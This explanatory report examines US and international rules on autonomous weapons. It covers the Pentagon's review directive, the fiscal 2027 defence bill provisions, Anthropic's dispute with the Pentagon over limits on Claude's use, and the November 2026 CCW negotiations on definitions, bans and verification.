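At the second review, the officials would want evidence that testers had tried the munition against likely countermeasures, such as decoy transmitters, and that crews had shown in training that they understood its limits. The department would also need a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the munition's use and surroundings. If the Air Force instead bought a finished weapon from abroad, it would presumably need only this second review.

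Nothing in either list sets a maximum search time. The officials could approve a nine-hour search over a populated province, or only a 20-minute search over a desert. An approval for the desert would probably not cover the province, because a modified weapon needs a new review if its intended surroundings, targets, missions or algorithms differ substantially from those already approved. This rule helps prevent a weapon from gradually being put to new uses. But "substantially" has no defined threshold, and engineers may make dozens of small changes, none of which seems to require a new review.

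The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the officials involved requests it for an urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the department to publish its waivers or approvals. Even with a waiver, the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. Those duties matter most in wartime, when officials are most likely to request waivers.

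### An order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), set a 90-day deadline that passed on 3 September. No revision of the 2023 text appears to be public, so that text remains the best guide to American policy.

The order worried some Democrats. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He told NOTUS that removing people from decisions about killing makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought the bigger problem was that any policy might be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, was less concerned about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought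 it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

Horowitz's confidence is reasonable when a malfunction would endanger the force using the weapon. That force has less incentive to reject an unreliable weapon when the likely victims are civilians far away, and the quick use of Maven's recommendations in Iran suggests that commanders sometimes accept poor checking to move faster.

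The department was also revising its targeting doctrine. Under the unpublished revision, which Bloomberg reported on 25 June, AI is expected to start some actions while a person monitors it. This would not necessarily conflict with Directive 3000.09. Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive allows software to find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire, as long as an operator selects the targets.

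It therefore matters which actions the software starts. Pointing a second camera at a suspicious vehicle saves an analyst some time, but if the software selects the vehicle for attack and proceeds unless someone objects, the analyst can veto the attack but no longer has to approve it.

### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the weapons.

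The text would require the department to design autonomous weapons so that operators can supervise them, commanders can intervene or stop them at every stage, and crews can take manual control if an enemy jams the weapons. It would also require records of the data and logic used to select targets and of what the operators did. A central repository would collect reports of failures, near misses and cases where a weapon selected the wrong target, even if it never fired. The repository is modeled on aviation safety reporting. It might have helped in 2003, when the units in Kuwait never learned of the false tracks one Patriot battery had seen.

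But the wording weakens several of these rules. In the U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, stopping the weapon and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that built a munition with no radio link could argue that supervision was not appropriate for its design. The qualification is understandable for a weapon that has to work under jamming, but it makes the duties depend on the design they were supposed to shape.

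| Matter | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's bill (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a weapon that needs review | Three senior officials, before development and before fielding | The research under secretary or another official the defense secretary names, in consultation with the vice chairman, at both stages |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
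| Software that helps people choose targets | Not covered unless it is part of a weapon | Covered if it supports lethal targeting |
| Supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks | Exempt from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles | Exempt from the human-judgment policy, design rules and review, with no such limit on what they defend |
| Records of target selection | No specific duty | Required as far as practicable |
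| Central record of failures and near misses | None | Required |
| AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | Not mentioned | Forbidden, unless another statute allows it |

The Arms Control Association describes the bill as codifying the existing review. Reviewers would check broadly the same things, but the bill would leave out the under secretary for policy, whose approval the directive requires at both stages. Putting the review into law would make it harder for a future secretary to abolish, though fewer senior officials would have to approve each weapon.

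The Senate text would also change the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive counts a munition as autonomous if its operator specifies only a type of target. The Senate text would not count a weapon as autonomous solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to acquire and track a "target class" that an operator designated. A manufacturer might use this to argue that a Harpy falls outside the rules. An opponent could reply that nine hours of searching is far more than terminal guidance, which usually means guidance in the last part of a flight. A separate exception in the bill covers only targets that an operator has designated individually, so the drafters may not have intended the manufacturer's broader reading.

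Besides banning AI nuclear launches, the bill would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would sort weapons into two levels by how dangerous they would be if they failed to act as designed. This helps decide how much testing a weapon needs, but not how much a commander must know before launch. NOTUS likewise found that the text did not explain what the required judgment would look like. The nuclear ban is clearer, though it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well.

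A separate section on the people who use the software would require exercises that assess automation bias and how well commanders can question or override a system. An exercise with planted false targets would fit this requirement well. The section would also require reviews after each use of force that can identify who was responsible. The department's independent test office would play a large part in enforcing the rules on weapons, but the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the year.

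The House committee went further on targeting software. Its version required the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or influences decisions about force, including software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said human planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a plan. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, favoured oversight but warned that Congress would need to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

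### Where the defence bill stands

The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debating it failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. Negotiators then worked from the Senate committee's draft and the House bill to write the compromise that Congress will vote on, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. The committee's announcement does not list which of the rules on autonomous weapons that senators proposed in June survived.

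The compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Another section covers the test office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports. The bill authorizes $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). When negotiators released the bill, it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

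### Anthropic's limit

Before Congress took up these bills, Anthropic had tried to keep its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Its terms with the Pentagon ruled out that use and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He said that current AI models are not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving their reliability. He did not argue that such weapons are wrong in themselves, and accepted that they might prove critical for national defence.

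The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company dictating the terms of the military's operational decisions. The two sides therefore seemed closer on the weapons than on who should set the limit. But "human involvement" could mean only that a person launches the weapon, so the Pentagon's assurance was weaker than the company's condition.

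On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. These early rulings concerned the government's treatment of the company, not who should limit the weapons.

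There are good reasons to let a supplier set such a condition. The developer of a model often knows more than its customer about how the model fails, and manufacturers routinely state the conditions in which their products are safe to use. A missile maker that had tested its seeker only over open sea would be right to warn an army against using it in a town. A company can also set a condition immediately, while Congress may take years to pass a law. If a company declines to sell for a particular use, the government can still look for another supplier.

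That freedom is also the main weakness of relying on suppliers. If four companies refused to let their models control weapons and a fifth agreed, the military could use the fifth company's model. Small specialised models can also guide a drone without help from a large AI company. A supplier can drop its limits under commercial pressure, and may be unable to check how a customer uses its software on a classified network.

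The Pentagon's objection also has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a commander needs to know before a battle that essential software will keep working. These concerns apply much less to a condition agreed in advance than to a company deciding during an operation which missions to support. The government can refuse such a condition and buy elsewhere, but punishing a company for proposing it is harder to justify, because that discourages other suppliers from saying openly what their products cannot do.

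Anthropic's condition also would not have covered much of the danger, because it applied to weapons that act with no human in the loop, and people approve the targets that Maven proposes. If an officer approved a strike on a school because an old database labelled it a military base, the strike would have complied with the condition, even if Claude had helped put the school on the target list.

A supplier's terms can therefore usefully state what a model can't safely do, but they shouldn't be the only limit on what an army may do with it. A statute would bind the military whichever supplier it used. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to include such protections in the defence bill. But the Senate committee's ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not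 have replaced Anthropic's condition, because a weapon with no human in the loop could still satisfy the ban if officials decided that the judgment exercised before launch was enough.

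## What have other states and international talks settled?

A U.S. law would bind only American forces, so limits on other countries' weapons would have to come from those countries or from an international agreement. Since 2014, states have discussed such an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States have agreed on a general description of autonomous weapons and on some measures for controlling them, but not on any new legal duty.

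### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not open treaty negotiations. According to JURIST, a legal news service, the group will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The group's previous mandate, from 2023, covered only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Drafting the instrument itself goes further, but its legal force is still undecided. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have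 been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal meetings being cancelled. Israel also opposed binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that, without clear common rules, each state would interpret the law in its own way.

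The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes them as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. A stricter count, in Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), found 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the 128, but the CCW does not decide by majority.

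### What the experts agreed in September

The conference worked from a report that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later, according to the transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (United Nations). The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with that law. It also lists measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

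According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes in the final week that removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch said that the risk measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's "use and anticipated effects" in different circumstances. This is a weaker test than reliability, because an army could meet it by understanding that its weapon mistakes one lorry in 50 for a tank.

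France listed other questions that the report leaves open, including when states must review a modified weapon and whether a weapon may change its own mission limits. An earlier draft would have barred changes to mission limits unless a person made or authorised them, so a munition that found nothing in its search area would have needed a person's approval to extend the search by a kilometre. Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate the law of war, because software might lawfully adjust itself within limits that people had set in advance.

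### The dispute over "control and human judgment"

For most of the talks, the phrase was "human judgment and control". In the last week, the chair proposed "control and human judgment", and that order remained. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript, records the debate. Israel had objected that readers could take the old phrase to mean ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates. Pakistan replied that the new phrase puts "human" only before "judgment", so somebody could claim a machine was controlling itself. As a compromise, the chair's draft specified that humans exercise the control "directly or indirectly".

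States also disagreed about when people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Under the chair's draft, people could rely on indirect control, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack will be lawful. Read literally, the draft would let a commander meet this requirement at launch, even if headquarters later cancels the operation that made the targets valuable. Norway objected that the law can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a forecast made in good faith would become a substitute for control.

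Both preferred wording based on an Irish proposal, which would also require people to remain able to act on their judgment while the weapon operates. Singapore considered this impossible for air defences that have seconds to react, and thought it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgment whenever the law required one.

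That answer works for a ship's gun, because the crew can decide when to switch it on and the law may require no further judgment during the next ten seconds. It is much harder to apply to a Harpy that flies for nine hours without a communications link, because its users would have to argue that nothing during the flight could oblige them to reconsider the attack.

Israel rejected the chair's wording for the opposite reason. It argued that the law of war does not require a human determination for each use, and wanted the text to require only that the use be lawful. The ICRC took a position between the two, holding that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in each specific attack.

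Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures were duties or suggestions. The draft listed limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale. The ICRC considered these a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel wanted the list introduced with "can include, where appropriate", which would let an army skip a time limit by deciding that one was not appropriate.

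The draft also no longer included an explicit limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored, although "scale of operation" arguably covered it. An explicit limit would give officers clearer guidance, since a commander can set a weapon to stop after two strikes and request new approval. With only the word "scale", officers would have to work out what to limit.

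States still disagreed about the adopted text. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, Turkey said for the record that the words about control set no legal standard beyond existing law. Panama complained that the text lacked some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most treaty proposals would prohibit certain autonomous weapons outright and set conditions for using the rest. France sees both elements in the report of the expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, but the prohibitions in the published drafts are modest. The group's December 2025 draft would prohibit attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, which the law of war already prohibits with any weapon. It would also have states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

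The ICRC's version goes further:

- It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- It would ban weapons designed or used to target people.
- It would restrict all others, by limiting them to objects that are military by nature, limiting how long, where and on what scale they operate, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring human supervision.

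The ICRC supports the second ban partly for a reason beyond the law of war, which is that armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify such weapons once they existed. The July 2026 draft included neither that ban nor the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked the experts to add both.

Critics say the ban on unpredictable weapons is unnecessary, since the law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective. Supporters could reply that a separate ban would make states establish whether a weapon's users can foresee its effects before fielding it. But the word "sufficiently" in the ban is as open to interpretation as the American phrase "sufficient reliability".

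The objection to the ban on targeting people is stronger in places with no civilians. An army guarding a remote island might argue that an autonomous gun firing at anyone who lands would kill only attackers, and would be more selective than mines or shelling. The ICRC answers that the attackers may be wounded or trying to surrender. An army could meet that concern by having a person control each shot, so the main effect of the ban would be that it needs more staff and fires more slowly.

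Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would also have a drawback for armies, because enemy troops could escape autonomous weapons by switching to ordinary pickups. This would put civilians' pickups in danger from piloted drones. But pickups are also the hardest targets for a sensor to identify, because a pickup looks the same whether it carries soldiers or vegetables.

Human Rights Watch objects that the draft prohibitions are too narrow. In January it asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. A munition could be predictable and aimed only at tanks yet still attack without anyone having judged the circumstances.

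### How a definition can empty a ban

A state can support a ban and give up almost nothing if the ban's definition covers few real weapons. The best-known example is China, which said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a working paper that year, it defined such a weapon as one that would, at a minimum, be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

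Hardly any army would want that weapon, and a weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal. But a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself would fall outside the ban if it had an off switch, or if it stopped learning once it left the factory.

Other governments have used narrow definitions too. In papers for the expert group, Russia has defined these weapons as fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance", which seems to exclude any drone that counts as a munition. A 2017 British doctrine publication reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, even though its ships carried Phalanx guns, which can detect and fire at targets automatically.

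The table applies these definitions to weapons in use. The entries are readings of the wording, not rulings by any government.

| Weapon | ICRC | China, 2018 | Russia | Britain, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Covered | Not covered: the crew can stop it | Probably not: a crew supervises it | Not covered |
| Harpy | Covered | Not covered: it attacks only radars | Probably not: it is a munition | Not covered |
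| Molniya drone, as Ukraine describes it | Covered | Not covered: it looks for certain objects | Probably not: it is a munition | Not covered |
| A robot that understands orders, learns, kills anyone and cannot be stopped | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Small changes in wording could also narrow the experts' definition. An early 2025 draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention. If "and" replaced "and/or", a manufacturer could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition because a person had identified the type of target. Article 36 (2025) warned that another phrase, "an integrated combination", could imply that all the parts must be in one machine. A launcher that takes its targets from software in a separate command post might then fall outside the definition.

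Unless the text rules it out, an army could also add a token button for somebody to press every few seconds and declare the weapon semi-autonomous. In 2024 the draft expressly covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36 (2024) welcomed this as a guard against bad-faith readings.

### Five governments

China, Russia, India, Israel and Britain accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether it needs new rules and who decides how much human control is enough.

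Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and regards human control as one possible way to comply with it rather than a separate rule. Both positions let a government approve its own methods, which is what Austria fears.

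Britain puts less weight on a person watching the weapon. It argues that control also comes from how an army governs its people and equipment, but says human judgment remains essential to applying the law. Its defence ministry has since replaced the 2017 approach with opposition to weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". In September Britain asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

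India asked for more time to deliberate, warned against stigmatising new technology, and suggested that states compare how they apply the agreed principles. China supported the "continuous development of rules" under the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. China's wording is the most favourable of the five to new rules, but it commits China to little until states settle the definition.

### What consensus does

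Because the CCW works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Even if each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 28% (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, governments do not decide independently, since they bargain and several reluctant ones can stay quiet while another objects.

The rule therefore gives the least willing states influence over every phrase. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* accuses a small group of abusing it to weaken strong language. The rule's defenders point out that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. South Korea argues that norms will be practical and effective only if those powers take part.

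A party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is bound only by the protocols it separately accepts, so the United States or Russia could let others adopt a protocol and then decline to join. They still have reasons to block one, because a widely accepted protocol could hurt their weapons sales and expose their conduct to more condemnation even if they stayed out.

Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough to request one, but they would probably still need consensus to adopt anything there.

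### Negotiating somewhere else

The UN General Assembly decides by majority and includes states that have not joined the CCW. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with India and Russia among those against. In 2024 it passed resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, which led to consultations in New York in May 2025. There, In den Bosch briefed delegates on the Geneva talks, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In November 2025 an Assembly committee backed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting no. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also start treaty negotiations or adopt a treaty text.

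In 2013, the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. In the 1990s, after CCW parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, states that wanted a ban negotiated one among themselves.

A treaty made this way could be stronger and quicker. It could ban weapons aimed at people, and governments outside it might still avoid those weapons because of the stigma or because their allies had joined. The landmine treaty helped cut production and trade well beyond its members.

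However, Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons might be harder to give up than mines, since an army short of pilots has few substitutes for them. A separate treaty could also leave two sets of rules in force, which India and South Korea oppose. South Africa wants to negotiate a treaty, but within the CCW.

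The two-year mandate gives supporters a reason to wait and a date by which to judge whether waiting has worked. Preparing an outside process in the meantime could help the CCW talks, because reluctant states would have more reason to compromise if they expected a treaty written without their input. The threat of an outside treaty is credible only if its supporters include some countries that make and use these weapons.

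### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missiles and test a factory for nerve agent, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person will choose its target. The same Mini Harpy can wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself. The December 2025 draft would let states keep the "minimum quantity necessary" of unlawful autonomous weapons for training and developing countermeasures, and then require their destruction. These rules make sense for hardware, but a banned program could fit on a memory card, and destroying one copy wouldn't show that no others exist.

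If inspectors could examine the software, and 50 of an army's 1,000 drones carried a banned program, a random check of 60 drones would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But the army could load the program after the inspectors left. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the permitted software and compare it at each visit. This would reveal any change, including routine updates, and someone would have to judge each one. Few governments would show a rival code that reveals how to deceive their weapons.

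Investigators can learn more after an attack, as Ukrainian officials did from the unencrypted code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. A state that wanted to hide what its software did could encrypt the code or make the computer erase itself. Radio silence alone would be weak evidence that a drone was autonomous, because a pilot can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable without any radio signal.

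Sealed logs could help a state that wants to show it complied. The weapon would record its settings, its target scores and any human commands in a form that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. After a disputed strike, neutral experts could examine the log without publishing it, but the state would still decide whether to hand it over.

Some rules would therefore be much easier to check than others. If a treaty banned weapons that target people, a recogniser with a category for "person" would be a reason to investigate, though not proof, because a weapon may recognise people in order to avoid them. Testers could find out by showing the software images of people and tanks and recording which it selects. A limit on flight time or the number of shots would also be fairly easy to test. Examining the weapon could not show whether its use had involved enough "control and human judgment",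 because the evidence would be in the commander's orders and knowledge.

The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. This would show what governments say they do, and exchanging test methods might show more, but the CCW has no inspectors to check either kind of information.
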